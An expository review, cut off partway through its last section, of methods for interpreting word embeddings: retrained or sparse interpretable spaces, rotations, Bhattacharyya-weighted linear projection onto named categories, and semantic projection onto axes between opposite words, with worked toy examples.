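# Interpreting word embeddings in their original space: linear projections and non-linear concept maps

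## Word vectors, concepts and the two choices in interpreting them

A word embedding represents each word in a vocabulary as a vector, a list of typically 300 numbers. A program learns these numbers from a large body of text without being given the words' meanings, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. Software for searching documents, classifying them or finding names in them takes these vectors as input.

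The individual numbers in a word vector are hard to interpret. The vector for "chair" might have 0.21 in its fifty-seventh place, and the person who trained the embedding could not explain what that number represents. Researchers have tried to solve this problem by relating the vectors to named concepts, such as "furniture" or "dangerous". Their methods differ in two ways that matter here. First, some keep the existing vectors, while others replace them. Second, some use a weighted sum to get a concept from a vector, while others use a neural network.

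### How text becomes vectors

Most of this work starts from one of two embeddings, Google's word2vec or Stanford's GloVe. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) proposed two versions of word2vec. One predicts a word from the average of the vectors of the words around it. The other, skip-gram, predicts the words within a certain distance of a given word, with more weight on the nearer ones.

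A proper probability for each guess would require a sum over the whole vocabulary, which can run to millions of words. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, therefore gave skip-gram a cheaper training rule, negative sampling. Every word has two vectors, one for its appearances as the word in the middle and one for its appearances as a neighbour, and both begin as random numbers. Suppose the program comes across "cushion" close to "chair". It computes the dot product of the middle vector of "chair" and the neighbour vector of "cushion" (multiply the two first numbers, the two second numbers and so on, and add up the results) and adjusts both vectors so that the dot product rises. Then it draws a few words at random, as few as two to five for a large text, and adjusts the vectors so that their dot products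 with "chair" fall. For one observed pair the quantity to maximise is

log σ(c · w) + log σ(−n₁ · w) + … + log σ(−nₖ · w)

where w is the vector of the middle word, c the neighbour vector of the word that really occurred, n₁ to nₖ the neighbour vectors of the random draws, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

This rule brings the vectors for "sofa" and "chair" closer together without referring to meaning. Both words occur near "cushion" and many of the same other words, so their vectors need large dot products with many of the same neighbour vectors. *An Analysis on the Learning Rules of the Skip-Gram Model* (2020) attributes the semantic information in the vectors to this convergence.

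GloVe training begins with a count over the whole text. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, motivate it with the words "ice" and "steam". In a corpus of 6 billion words, "solid" is 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", while "gas" is about twelve times as likely near "steam". "Water" goes with both words and "fashion" with neither, and their ratios are close to one (1.36 and 0.96). So the ratios pick out what distinguishes ice from steam. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, which means that if dot products match the logarithms of the counts, differences between vectors will carry these ratios. GloVe accordingly fits, for every pair of words that occur together,

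w · c + b + b′ ≈ log X

where X is the number of times the second word occurs near the first and b and b′ are constants, one for each word. Rare pairs get less weight, because their counts are noisy.

The two methods are closely related. Pennington and colleagues show that skip-gram's original objective, summed over all positions in the text, depends on the text only through the same counts. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) builds on a stronger result from the year before, that such models learn the dominant patterns (the top eigenvectors) of a normalised table of co-occurrences. Extra dimensions add progressively finer patterns, as *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) notes. Whatever someone reads out of a word vector must therefore come from which words appear near each other or from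 the reading method itself.

### Cosine similarity, and why a single number means little

People usually compare two vectors by their cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between them. It equals the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths, so the lengths themselves don't affect it. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Here are six words with invented vectors in two dimensions.

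| Word | Vector | The same vector after a turn |
|---|---|---|
| chair | (4, 3) | (5, 0) |
| sofa | (3, 4) | (4.8, 1.4) |
| tiger | (−3, 4) | (0, 5) |
| wolf | (−4, 3) | (−1.4, 4.8) |
| rifle | (4, −3) | (1.4, −4.8) |
| spoon | (−3, −4) | (−4.8, −1.4) |

Every vector has length 5, which keeps the arithmetic easy. "Chair" and "sofa" have the dot product 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 24, hence the cosine 24/25 = 0.96. "Chair" and "tiger" come to 0, and "chair" and "spoon" to −0.96. (The numbers are contrived. In a real embedding one would expect spoons to be closer to furniture than that.)

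The right-hand column shows the same six points rotated clockwise by about 37 degrees around the origin. The rotation preserves all lengths and cosines but changes the individual numbers. For example, the second number of "chair" goes from 3 to 0, and the first number of "tiger" from −3 to 0. Anyone who had interpreted the first number would have to interpret it again, although nothing about the words has changed. Training does not favour either column, because word vectors enter the objectives of skip-gram and GloVe only through their dot products with neighbour vectors, and these dot products stay the same if both sets of vectors rotate together.

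*Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) points out that any invertible linear transformation of the word vectors, not only a rotation, leaves skip-gram's fit unchanged, provided the neighbour vectors undergo the compensating transformation. For example, doubling the first number of every word in the table and halving the first number of every neighbour vector doesn't change the fit to the text, but it lowers the cosine between "chair" and "tiger" from 0 to −0.58. Cosine similarity is therefore less reliable than its popularity suggests. In *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019) warn that, because of this freedom, when one embedding beats another on word tests, the reason may largely be an arbitrary choice among equally good solutions.

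The dimensions of real embeddings are about as hard to interpret as this argument predicts. Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, looked up the dimensions in which "mathematics" has its most extreme values and listed the other words that are extreme there. One list for GloVe was "kashmir, algorithms, heat, computational", and one for word2vec was "ore, greens, badminton, hymns, clay". Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2017), in *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, measured interpretability across a whole GloVe embedding by checking how far the words in human-made categories cluster at the top or bottom of each dimension. GloVe scored 12.0 per cent and random numbers scored 5.1 per cent. They call GloVe's score close to the random level, which slightly understates its interpretability, since they also found a dimension that singles out the sciences quite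 well.

Directions and differences between word vectors can carry meaning even though the axes are arbitrary and single numbers do not, so a concept reader can use them. For example, Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the vector for "Spain" from that for "Madrid" and adding that for "France" gives a result closer to "Paris" than to any other word.

### Instances, concepts and maps

A concept is a category or property that a person can name and understand, and an instance is a word or phrase that falls under it, as "chair" falls under "furniture". A concept space has one dimension for each chosen concept. To interpret a word vector, one maps it into this space, which gives it a score for each concept. These scores are the vector's concept activation profile.

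In a linear map, each score is a fixed weighted sum of the vector's numbers, possibly plus a constant. If x and y are the two numbers in the middle column of the table, x + y − 4 works as a score for "furniture", because "chair" and "sofa" score 3 and every other word scores −3 or less. Increasing x by one raises this score by exactly one for any word.

"Dangerous", which should pick out "tiger", "wolf" and "rifle", is harder. "Wolf" and "rifle" are exact opposites in the table, so their scores in any weighted sum add up to twice the constant. The same is true of "sofa" and "spoon", so no weighted sum can put both words of the first pair above a threshold and both words of the second pair below it. The formula |x − y| − |x + y| does separate them, giving 6 for the three dangerous words and −6 for the other three. The effect of x on this score depends on y. When y is 3, moving x from −4 to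 4 leads from "wolf" to "chair" and lowers the score from 6 to −6, but when y is −3, the same move raises it from −6 to 6.

Such a map is non-linear. Researchers rarely write the formula themselves. Instead, they train a multilayer perceptron, a neural network with at least one layer of units between input and output, in which each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a non-linear function to it. If that function turns negative sums into zero and leaves other sums unchanged, four units are enough to compute the danger score, two for each absolute value. Only experiments on real embeddings can show whether the concepts people care about are arranged like "furniture" or like "dangerous" in this toy example.

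### What the readings are for

The most obvious reason to interpret word vectors is that other systems use them. In *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022) regard understanding embeddings as key to explaining those systems, and they consider directly interpreting single dimensions an open problem. Benchmarks do not provide this understanding because, as Şenel and colleagues remark, an embedding can do better on a test without revealing anything about the semantic structure it captures.

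Reading a vector in terms of concepts can also expose a bias. If the vector for an occupation scored high on a concept such as "male", that association would be part of the input to a program that used these vectors to sort job applications, and nobody would notice it by looking at the 300 raw numbers.

Some vectors belong to no word. For example, "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" lies near "Paris" but is not the vector for "Paris". Schwarzenberg, Raithel and Harbecke (2019), in *Neural Vector Conceptualization for Word Vector Space Interpretation*, had another source of such vectors in mind, namely techniques from image research that search for the input to which a network responds most strongly. With word vectors, such a search may well end at a point where there is no word, and looking up the nearest word instead may mislead. In the table, the point halfway between "chair" and "tiger"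 is (0.5, 3.5), and its nearest word by cosine is "sofa", at 0.88. The point's furniture score of exactly 0, midway between the two pieces of furniture and the closest outsiders, describes it better than "sofa" does.

### Two separate choices

Papers often don't separate the question of what happens to the original vectors from the question of what kind of map produces the scores. Schwarzenberg and colleagues use one sentence of their abstract to distinguish their method from earlier ones on both points. Saha and colleagues classify methods by whether they transform a trained space or change the training objective, a division that doesn't take linearity into account.

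Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2018), in *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure*, train new GloVe vectors instead of keeping the original ones, adding a term to the training objective that raises one chosen coordinate in the vectors of words from the same concept group. (Others cite an earlier version as Koç et al.) The method does not map the old vectors to the new ones, so there is no map to classify as linear or non-linear. It is linear only in the limited sense that a concept's score is a single coordinate of the new vector, which is a weighted sum with one weight of 1 and the rest 0.

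SPINE also produces a new space, but it starts from existing vectors. A network computes 1,000 weighted sums of a vector's 300 numbers, then raises anything below 0 to 0 and lowers anything above 1 to 1. This clipping makes the step non-linear, while the step that reconstructs the old vector from the new one is linear. The non-linearity is mild because a SPINE unit can only rise or stay flat as its weighted sum grows, so no single unit could separate the three dangerous words of the toy vocabulary from the other three. The new dimensions also have no names, so someone has to name them by looking at their leading words.

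The remaining two methods leave the vectors as they are. Şenel and colleagues (2017) multiply standardised GloVe vectors by a table of weights to get scores for 110 named categories. Schwarzenberg and colleagues' neural vector conceptualization (NVC) uses a multilayer perceptron to score word2vec vectors on 637 named concepts.

| | Linear | Non-linear |
|---|---|---|
| **New space replaces the vectors** | Şenel and colleagues (2018), in the reading of a coordinate only | Subramanian and colleagues (SPINE), in the encoding step |
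| **Original vectors stay** | Şenel and colleagues (2017) | Schwarzenberg and colleagues (NVC) |

The two rows differ less than the table makes it seem. SPINE and NVC both feed an existing vector into a network that outputs a longer list of numbers. Subramanian and colleagues use SPINE's list as a new embedding and test it in place of the old one on ordinary language tasks, whereas the NVC scores describe a vector that stays in use. "Staying in the original space" therefore refers to the input, since NVC's output is a concept space, as is the linear method's.

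Like NVC, the 2017 linear method interprets the original space, as Schwarzenberg and colleagues acknowledge in their introduction. They object that a linear mapping cannot model non-linear relations, so NVC adds a non-linear step. The published results cannot show how much this step adds, because the two methods also use different embeddings and score different concepts.

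## Replacing the space with one whose dimensions are readable

One remedy for an embedding with meaningless coordinates is to build another whose coordinates are interpretable. Researchers have trained new vectors with a named concept for each coordinate, converted existing vectors into longer ones that are mostly zeros, and rotated existing vectors until an axis lines up with a concept. Most of them judge the result with a version of the same test.

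### The word intrusion test

The test comes from research on topic models, programs that sort the words of a text collection into themes. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015) applied it to word vectors in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*. They ranked the vocabulary by its values in one dimension, took the top four words and added an intruder, a word from the bottom half of the ranking that is in the top 10 per cent of some other dimension. A judge saw the five words in random order and had to find the intruder. In "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", the intruder is "identity". A judge who guesses is right 20 per cent of the time. If judges usually succeed, the top four words must have something recognisable in common.

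Scores depend heavily on which dimensions the experimenters pick, so scores from different papers are not comparable. Faruqui and colleagues took the 25 dimensions with the greatest variance from each of four embeddings, and judges found the intruder in 57 per cent of cases before any recoding. Subramanian and colleagues tested every dimension of GloVe and word2vec and got 23 and 26 per cent, hardly better than guessing. The test also leaves out nearly the whole vocabulary, since a dimension with four coherent words at the top passes even if its other values follow no pattern.

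### Training new vectors with named coordinates

The 2018 method of Şenel and colleagues takes a text corpus and a thesaurus as input. They cut Roget's Thesaurus into 300 groups of related words, such as "warfare", "food" and "judgment", and assigned each group to one of 300 coordinates. Training then minimises GloVe's usual error plus an extra term. For two words that occur together X times, the cost is

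f(X) · [ (w · c + b + b′ − log X)² + k · (Σ g(wₗ) + Σ g(cₗ)) ]

Here f(X) is the weight that GloVe gives to the pair. One sum runs over the coordinates l whose groups contain the first word, and the other over those whose groups contain the second, so a word in no group adds nothing. The function g falls as its input grows, and equals ½e^(−2x) for x below 0.5 and 1/(4ex) otherwise. Its value is 3.7 for a coordinate of −1, 0.5 for 0 and only 0.05 for 2. Training therefore raises the "judgment" coordinate of "award", which is in that group, but raising it further soon reduces the loss very little. The constant k, set to 0.1, controls how much the two sums count relative to the fit to the text.

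Only 16,242 of the 287,847 words in the vocabulary belong to a group. Many others also rise in a related coordinate because GloVe's own term in the objective keeps words with similar neighbours together. For example, "committee" and "academy" rose in the "judgment" coordinate and "insurgency" in the "warfare" coordinate, although none of them is in the relevant group. The same mechanism can also raise unrelated words. The leading words for "taste" include "polish", presumably in the sense of refinement, and with it "warsaw" and "kraków".

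In the word intrusion test, five participants averaged 85 correct answers out of 300 (28 per cent) for plain GloVe and 212 (71 per cent) for the new vectors. On a later version of the researchers' 2017 automatic interpretability measure, the score rose from 29.2 to 65.2 when a category needed at least five words, and from 19.2 to 45.9 when it needed at least ten. On ordinary tests, accuracy on analogies barely changed, from 70.99 to 71.15 per cent. Average correlation with human ratings of word similarity over 13 datasets rose from 0.552 to 0.579, but I would not credit readability for that gain.

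A thesaurus records human judgments about which words belong together, so the new vectors were trained with information that plain GloVe lacked. For sentiment classification, Şenel and colleagues report about 78 per cent for the new vectors but give two different figures for plain GloVe, 72.6 and 77.3, so the gain on this task may be as small as one point.

The extra term does not prevent a concept from also being encoded in other coordinates. *Interpretable Word Embeddings via Informative Priors* (2019), which uses prior distributions to tie dimensions such as gender and sentiment to chosen words, reports some difficulty isolating concepts completely.

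A retrained embedding also can't be used to explain a system that already runs on other vectors. Suppose a firm sorts job applications with a classifier built on Google's word2vec. The firm couldn't use the "judgment" coordinate of a newly trained vector for "nurse" to interpret the numbers this classifier receives. It would need a large corpus to train the new vectors, and would then have to retrain the classifier on them.

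### Sparse codes

Faruqui and colleagues need neither the corpus nor a thesaurus. They start from finished vectors and look for a set of basis vectors, the columns of a matrix D, such that each word vector x is close to a weighted sum of a few of them. For 300-dimensional embeddings they use 3,000 basis vectors. The weights make up the word's new vector a. The quantity to minimise is

Σ ( |x − Da|² + λ|a|₁ ) + τ|D|²

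where the sum runs over the vocabulary. The first term is the error in reconstructing x. |a|₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and because small weights cost as much per unit as large ones, it pays to drop many of them altogether. More than 90 per cent end up as zeros. The last term keeps D small, since otherwise large basis vectors would allow tiny weights and make the penalty on them pointless. In one variant the weights can't be negative, and in another every weight that isn't zero becomes 1.

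These codes raised the judges' accuracy in the word intrusion test from 57 to 71 per cent. They also did better than the original vectors on seven benchmark tasks, by 4.2 points on average over the four embeddings.

SPINE, whose clipped units the previous section described, is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input from an intermediate list of numbers. Its loss is

mean |x − x′|² + Σ max(0, mₕ − 0.15)² + mean Σ zₕ(1 − zₕ)

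where x′ is the reconstructed vector, zₕ the value of unit h for a word, between 0 and 1, and mₕ the average of that value over the vocabulary. The middle term penalises units that are too active on average. A unit could avoid this penalty by taking the value 0.15 for every word, which would make it useless for telling words apart. The last term rules that out. It charges such a unit 0.15 × 0.85, or about 0.13, for each word, and charges nothing to a unit that is 1 for 15 per cent of the words and 0 for the rest.

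Subramanian and colleagues ran the word intrusion test on 300 random dimensions of each recoded embedding. Three workers answered each question, and the majority vote counted as the answer. They cut Faruqui's codes to 1,000 dimensions to match the size of their own.

| Starting vectors | Original, % correct | Faruqui and colleagues, % correct | SPINE, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 22.97 | 28.18 | 68.35 |
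| word2vec | 26.08 | 41.75 | 74.83 |

SPINE's lead probably comes at least partly from its loss, although Subramanian and colleagues attribute it to SPINE's non-linear transformation, in contrast to linear matrix factorisation. When they put an absolute-value penalty into their own network, coherence was lower for the same reconstruction error. The comparison with Faruqui's method doesn't establish their explanation, because that method is also non-linear. Only its reconstruction is linear, as in SPINE, since the weights that minimise a sum containing absolute values are not fixed weighted sums of x. The two methods also differ in their losses and tuning. Subramanian and colleagues chose SPINE's settings by an automatic measure of coherence known to agree with human judgments, while Faruqui and colleagues chose theirs by word similarity.

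Starting from GloVe, SPINE improved all six later classification tasks, but starting from word2vec it improved three and harmed three. Agreement with human similarity ratings fell from 66.8 to 64.8 for GloVe and from 68.4 to 62.8 for word2vec. With 2,000 units, the dimensions became even more readable, but performance on later tasks fell severely. These results cover only about 17,000 frequent words. When Şenel and colleagues trained SPINE on their vocabulary of 287,847 words, its similarity score was 0.207 against GloVe's 0.552, and its analogy accuracy was 12.6 per cent against 71.0. Faruqui's codes lost much less, scoring 0.538 and 54.5 per cent. Şenel and colleagues were testing SPINE as a competitor, with settings chosen for a small vocabulary, so better tuning might recover some of the loss.

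Faruqui's dimensions, like SPINE's, have to be named after they are learned, which may be impossible for one whose top words are "stadium, belt, championship, toll, ride, coach". *Word Equations* (2020) avoids this problem by using words and grammatical features as the components, so each already has a name. "Carbon" becomes 0.79 × nitrogen + 0.3 × fossil + 0.11 × global and so on, with a negative weight for capitalisation. A reader still has to work out which property of carbon the 0.79 of nitrogen stands for, and some terms are hard to interpret at all, such as the very small negative weight for "witches" in the equation for "reefs".

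A sparse code doesn't need a list of concepts drawn up beforehand, so it can reveal concepts that a list would have missed. For "remote", SPINE produced one dimension whose top words include "villages" and "hamlet" and another whose top words include "button", "buttons" and "click". The sparse autoencoders that researchers now train on the activations of language models have the same advantage.

### Rotation

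A matrix Q is orthogonal if QᵀQ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. For any two vectors u and v it follows that

(Qu) · (Qv) = uᵀQᵀQv = uᵀv = u · v

|Qu − Qv|² = |Q(u − v)|² = |u − v|²

where the second line applies the first to u − v and itself. All dot products, lengths, cosines and distances survive, and multiplying by Qᵀ brings the old vectors back. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) separates rotation from projection on the ground that rotation loses no information. There is a practical benefit too. If a classifier begins by taking weighted sums of a word vector's numbers, one can rotate its weights together with the vectors and every sum stays the same. A readable axis in the rotated space thus describes the vectors that the classifier already uses, which a retrained space cannot do.

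Park, Bak and Oh (2017), in *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability*, choose the rotation without any labels. They borrow a technique from factor analysis, which psychologists use to find out which items of a questionnaire measure the same thing. If a(i, j) is the value of word i in dimension j after the rotation, they minimise

(1 − κ) · Σ a(i, j)² a(i, l)² + κ · Σ a(i, j)² a(k, j)²

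over different dimensions j and l in the left sum and different words i and k in the right one. The left sum is small if each word has large values in only a few dimensions, and the right sum is small if each dimension has large values for only a few words. Values of κ near zero worked best. A random dimension of the skip-gram vectors had "householder, asked, indicted, there, ethnic" at the top, and a random dimension after rotation had "twitter, facebook, youtube, myspace, internet". Scores for similarity and analogies stayed exactly the same, as the algebra requires.

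*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* describes this method as validated by human judges, but Park and colleagues considered judges impractical for so many conditions. They instead divided the average cosine distance between the intruder and a dimension's top five words by the average distance among those five. The best rotation raised this ratio from 1.258 to 1.596 for skip-gram and from 1.095 to 1.289 for GloVe. Faruqui's sparse codes scored lower than the original vectors on this ratio, although they had done better with human judges, so the ratio is a doubtful substitute for human judgment.

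Zobnin (2017), in *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, proved a result that seems to contradict any such gain. He scales all vectors to length 1 and defines the interpretability of dimension k as

Σ a(i, k) a(j, k) (wᵢ · wⱼ)

summed over all pairs of words i and j. The score is high if similar words have similar values in that dimension. Adding it up over all dimensions turns the products a(i, k) a(j, k) into another wᵢ · wⱼ, so the total is Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)². This contains nothing except dot products, and no rotation changes those. Take "chair", "sofa" and "tiger" from the toy table, scaled to length 1. Before the turn, the two dimensions score 2.08 and 2.92, and after it 3.76 and 1.24. The total is 5.00 both times.

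By Zobnin's measure, a rotation can therefore make some dimensions more interpretable only by making others less so. This need not hold for Park's ratio, which uses five words per dimension and has no fixed total, so both findings can be true. Zobnin suggests comparing his measure with human judgments. He also made use of the redistribution by rotating to the principal axes, which puts as much interpretability as possible into the first dimensions. In two separately trained Russian embeddings, the words with the most extreme values on these dimensions were largely the same.

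Finding an axis for a concept chosen in advance requires labelled words. *Ultradense Word Embeddings by Orthogonal Transformation* (Rothe, Ebert and Schütze, 2016) presents Densifier, a method that uses a lexicon in which each word is labelled +1 or −1, for instance for positive or negative sentiment. Densifier trains an orthogonal matrix to place words with different labels far apart on a chosen coordinate and words with the same label close together. Each training step makes the matrix slightly non-orthogonal, so the program then replaces it with the nearest orthogonal matrix. For Twitter vectors, the most positive words included "#blessed" and "#happy", although the lexicon contained no hashtags.

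Dufter and Schütze (2019), in *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings*, squared the distances in this objective, which makes it solvable without step-by-step training. If d is the difference between the vectors of two words, the axis q is the vector of length 1 that maximises

qᵀAq, with A = α Σ ddᵀ − β Σ ddᵀ

where the first sum covers pairs with different labels, the second pairs with the same label, and α and β are weights. The solution is the eigenvector of A with the largest eigenvalue. Dufter and Schütze call the method DensRay. Over eight tests of sentiment and concreteness, its average rank correlation with human-made lexicons was 0.581, against 0.580 for Densifier, whose training sometimes went wrong. A linear support vector machine, a standard classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary, reached 0.618. So for scoring words on one concept the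 rotation has no advantage over an ordinary linear classifier. Its advantage is that the rest of the space stays intact.

Rotations cannot produce structure that the vectors lack. Densifier's rank correlation on English news vectors was about 0.62 for sentiment and concreteness but 0.36 for word frequency. Rothe and colleagues explain that rare words can occur in the same contexts as frequent ones, so a vector holds little information about frequency. Part of the gap may come from the test, which ranked words within the 5,000 most frequent, although Densifier was trained on a much cruder contrast. A rotation may also fail to expose structure that is present, because each rotated coordinate is still a weighted sum of the original ones. For example, no rotation of the toy table yields an axis on which both "wolf" and "rifle" are high.

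### Using the readable vectors directly

The case for a new space is strongest when a later system will be built on it. Subramanian and colleagues point out that the last layer of a typical classifier weights each of its inputs, and that explaining a prediction requires knowing what the heavily weighted inputs represent. If those inputs are readable coordinates, the explanation refers directly to the numbers used in the prediction, without relying on a separate map from vectors to concepts.

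A readable space can also require less computation. Rothe and colleagues classified tweets as positive, negative or neutral with 40 of Densifier's coordinates instead of the original 400. Accuracy fell from 66.6 to 66.2 per cent, which is not a significant difference, and training ran about 21 times as fast.

One of Şenel and colleagues' baselines is more interesting than their main method for someone who only wants to interpret existing vectors. They averaged the plain GloVe vectors of the words in each Roget group and projected every GloVe vector onto the 300 averages, with no retraining. On their automatic measure, this scored 64.95 against 65.19 for the retrained vectors when a category needed five words, and 54.02 against 45.87 when it needed ten. The 300 scores performed poorly as an embedding, with a similarity score of 0.252 and only 12 per cent of the semantic analogies right, and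 Şenel and colleagues count this against the baseline. But this matters only if the scores replace the GloVe vectors. Using the scores only to describe the GloVe vectors leaves those vectors' performance unchanged.

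## Linear projection of the original vectors onto named concepts

Projecting GloVe vectors onto the averages of word groups is about the simplest way to score them on named concepts. Şenel and colleagues (2017) used these averages as a baseline and proposed another linear map, whose weights also depend on how the rest of the vocabulary is distributed. Other researchers also use linear maps but define a concept by a pair of opposites instead of a list of members, so that "size" becomes the direction from "small" to "large".

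### Categories and their words

Şenel and colleagues needed enough words in each category to estimate a distribution. The existing HyperLex dataset has 1,399 categories but only about two words in each, so they took 168 word lists from an educational website. They removed lists based only on grammar, such as adverbs, and very specific lists, such as good luck symbols. They also removed all words outside the 50,000 most frequent in English Wikipedia. The resulting dataset, SEMCAT, has 6,559 different words in 110 categories, averaging 91 words per category.

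A word can belong to a SEMCAT category without being a kind of the thing the category names. The "car" list contains kinds of car, such as "jeep", "taxi" and "convertible", but "cooking" contains "bake", "dough" and "oil", and "science" contains "microscope" and "theory". A high score for "science" therefore means that a word is related to science, not that it names a science. This was deliberate, since people group words by many relations other than "is a kind of".

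### From word lists to weights

For each category, the method gives a weight to each of GloVe's 300 dimensions. The average value of the category's words would be a poor weight because it ignores the values of other words. Words in the "jobs" category average 0.44 in dimension 57 and 0.38 in dimension 221, but of these two, only dimension 57 helps to tell job words from other words, because the whole vocabulary averages −0.05 in dimension 57 and 0.37 in dimension 221.

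Şenel and colleagues instead compare the values of the category's words with the values of all other words, using the Bhattacharyya distance, which grows as two distributions overlap less. For normal distributions it simplifies to

D = ½ ln[ (σp² + σq²) / (2σpσq) ] + ¼ (μp − μq)² / (σp² + σq²)

where μp and σp are the mean and standard deviation of the category's words in that dimension, and μq and σq those of the other words. The first term depends only on the two spreads and is zero if they are equal. The second depends on the difference between the means, relative to the spreads. The distance has no upper limit, but the largest of the 33,000 values for GloVe and SEMCAT was 0.63. The assumption of normality is reasonable here, since 255 of the 300 dimensions passed a test for it and the other 45 came close.

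The score of a word for category j is then

score(j) = Σ s(i, j) · [ D(i, j) / Σ D(k, j) ] · (xᵢ − mᵢ) / dᵢ

where the outer sum runs over the dimensions i, the sum in the denominator runs over all dimensions k, and xᵢ is the word's value in dimension i. The last factor standardises this value, using the mean mᵢ and standard deviation dᵢ of the whole vocabulary, because the distances also measure departures from the general mean and spread. The division in the middle makes each category's weights add up to 1. Without it, a category of closely related words such as "metals", which has large distances in most dimensions, would get higher scores than a diffuse one such as "pirate". The sign s(i, j) is +1 if the category's mean lies above that of the other words and −1 if it lies below. The distance itself cannot supply this sign, because it squares the difference.

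Everything in the formula except xᵢ is fixed once the weights are computed, so the score is a weighted sum of the xᵢ plus a constant. Multiplying the 50,000 × 300 matrix of standardised values by the 300 × 110 matrix of weights gives every word's score for every category.

### A dimension in which the cars lie close together

Şenel and colleagues use dimension 133 to explain why they include the spreads. The words in the "car" category average −0.08 there, close to the average of −0.04 for all words. But their standard deviation is 0.15, against 0.35 for the vocabulary. If one takes the figures for the whole vocabulary as those of the other words, the distance is

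½ ln(0.145 / 0.105) + ¼ (0.0016 / 0.145) = 0.161 + 0.003 = 0.164

About 98 per cent of it comes from the difference in spread. That difference does carry information about cars, because a value far from −0.08 is evidence that a word does not name a car. However, the score cannot use this information. The car mean is slightly below the general mean, so the weight is negative and the score always rises as the value falls. The table shows the consequences for three values. The last column assumes normal distributions.

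| Value in dimension 133 | Position relative to the cars | Contribution to the "car" score, as a multiple of the weight | Frequency among cars relative to all words |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.39 | two car-spreads below their mean | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| −0.08 | at their mean | 0.11 | 2.35 |
| 0.07 | one car-spread above their mean | −0.31 | 1.49 |

In this dimension, a word with a value of −0.39 gains about nine times as much as a typical car word, although that value is less than half as common among car words as in the vocabulary. A word at 0.07 loses, although that value is more common among car words than in the vocabulary. About 40 per cent of car words should lie above −0.04 and so lose something.

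The spread term makes the problem worse. It increases the dimension's weight before normalisation about sixtyfold, from a distance of 0.003 based on the means alone, while the direction of the dimension's effect still depends on a tiny difference in means. To use the narrow spread properly, a score would have to rise as the dimension's value approached about −0.08 and fall beyond it. A network with a hidden layer can represent this pattern, unlike a weighted sum.

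Şenel and colleagues chose dimension 133 as an example because of its unusual spread, and they do not report how many large weights arise in the same way. Errors in single dimensions may also partly cancel when 300 dimensions are summed.

### Testing the category scores

Their main test checks whether the weights can identify category words that were not used to compute them. For each category, they computed weights from a random 60 per cent of its words and ranked the rest of the vocabulary by the resulting score. They then counted how many of the category's remaining n words ranked in the top n, 3n or 5n. They repeated this for ten random splits and varied how many weights to keep, setting all but the largest to zero. They compared these Bhattacharyya weights with category centres, which use the average vector of the category's words as the weights. With only the 25 largest weights per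 category, the Bhattacharyya method found more of the remaining words than the centres did with any number of weights.

This result does not establish that the spread term is useful, because the new weights also differ from the centres in two other ways. They are calculated from standardised vectors, and they subtract the mean of the other words. The centres were averages of raw values, so in the "jobs" example they give dimension 221 nearly as much weight as dimension 57. A fairer comparison would use the difference between the two means in standardised units, without the spread term, but Şenel and colleagues did not test this.

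On the automatic interpretability measure, the category scores reached 71.3 per cent and the scores from centres reached 51.5 per cent, both far above plain GloVe. These figures are less informative than the retrieval test because the measure uses the same words that determined the weights.

The profiles of single words look sensible. "Soldier" scores high for "jobs", "people", "weapons" and "pirate", although none of these lists contains it. The "jobs" score corrects an omission in the list, since a soldier has a job. The "pirate" score is correct only in the sense that soldiers and pirates appear in similar texts. The profiles from centres are flatter and distinguish categories less well.

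Rotating the whole embedding changes a word's score from Bhattacharyya weights, but not its dot product with a category centre, because the Bhattacharyya method computes distances separately for each dimension. In the toy vocabulary of six words, with "chair" and "sofa" as the category "furniture", the formula above gives "rifle" a furniture score of 0.09 before the rotation and 0.40 after it, while its dot product with the furniture centre stays at 3.5. Şenel and colleagues trained GloVe again from a different random start and found nearly identical patterns of weights, apart from the order of the dimensions. The effect may therefore be small in practice, but they compared category weights, not the scores of individual words.

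### Projection onto a line between opposites

Some concepts, such as size, are hard to represent with a list of members. Every animal has a size, and a list of big things would mix whales with cities. Since the 1950s, psychologists have measured such properties with the semantic differential, a questionnaire that asks people to place a word such as "love" on a scale between two opposites. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022) built the same kind of scale from word vectors in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*.

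The size axis is the average of the vectors for "large", "big" and "huge" minus the average of the vectors for "small", "little" and "tiny". An animal's size score is the dot product of its vector with this axis. People consider dolphins and alligators similar in size but very different in danger. Separate scores for size and danger can express both facts, whereas a single cosine between the two words' vectors cannot.

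Grand and colleagues tested 17 such properties on nine categories, including animals, clothing, sports, professions and world cities, most with 50 words each. They chose which properties to pair with each category partly by their own judgment and partly by asking people which descriptions were likely, because some pairings, such as first names with temperature, make little sense. For each pairing, 25 people recruited online rated every word on a slider from 0 to 100. They dropped four pairings because the raters disagreed too much, which left 52.

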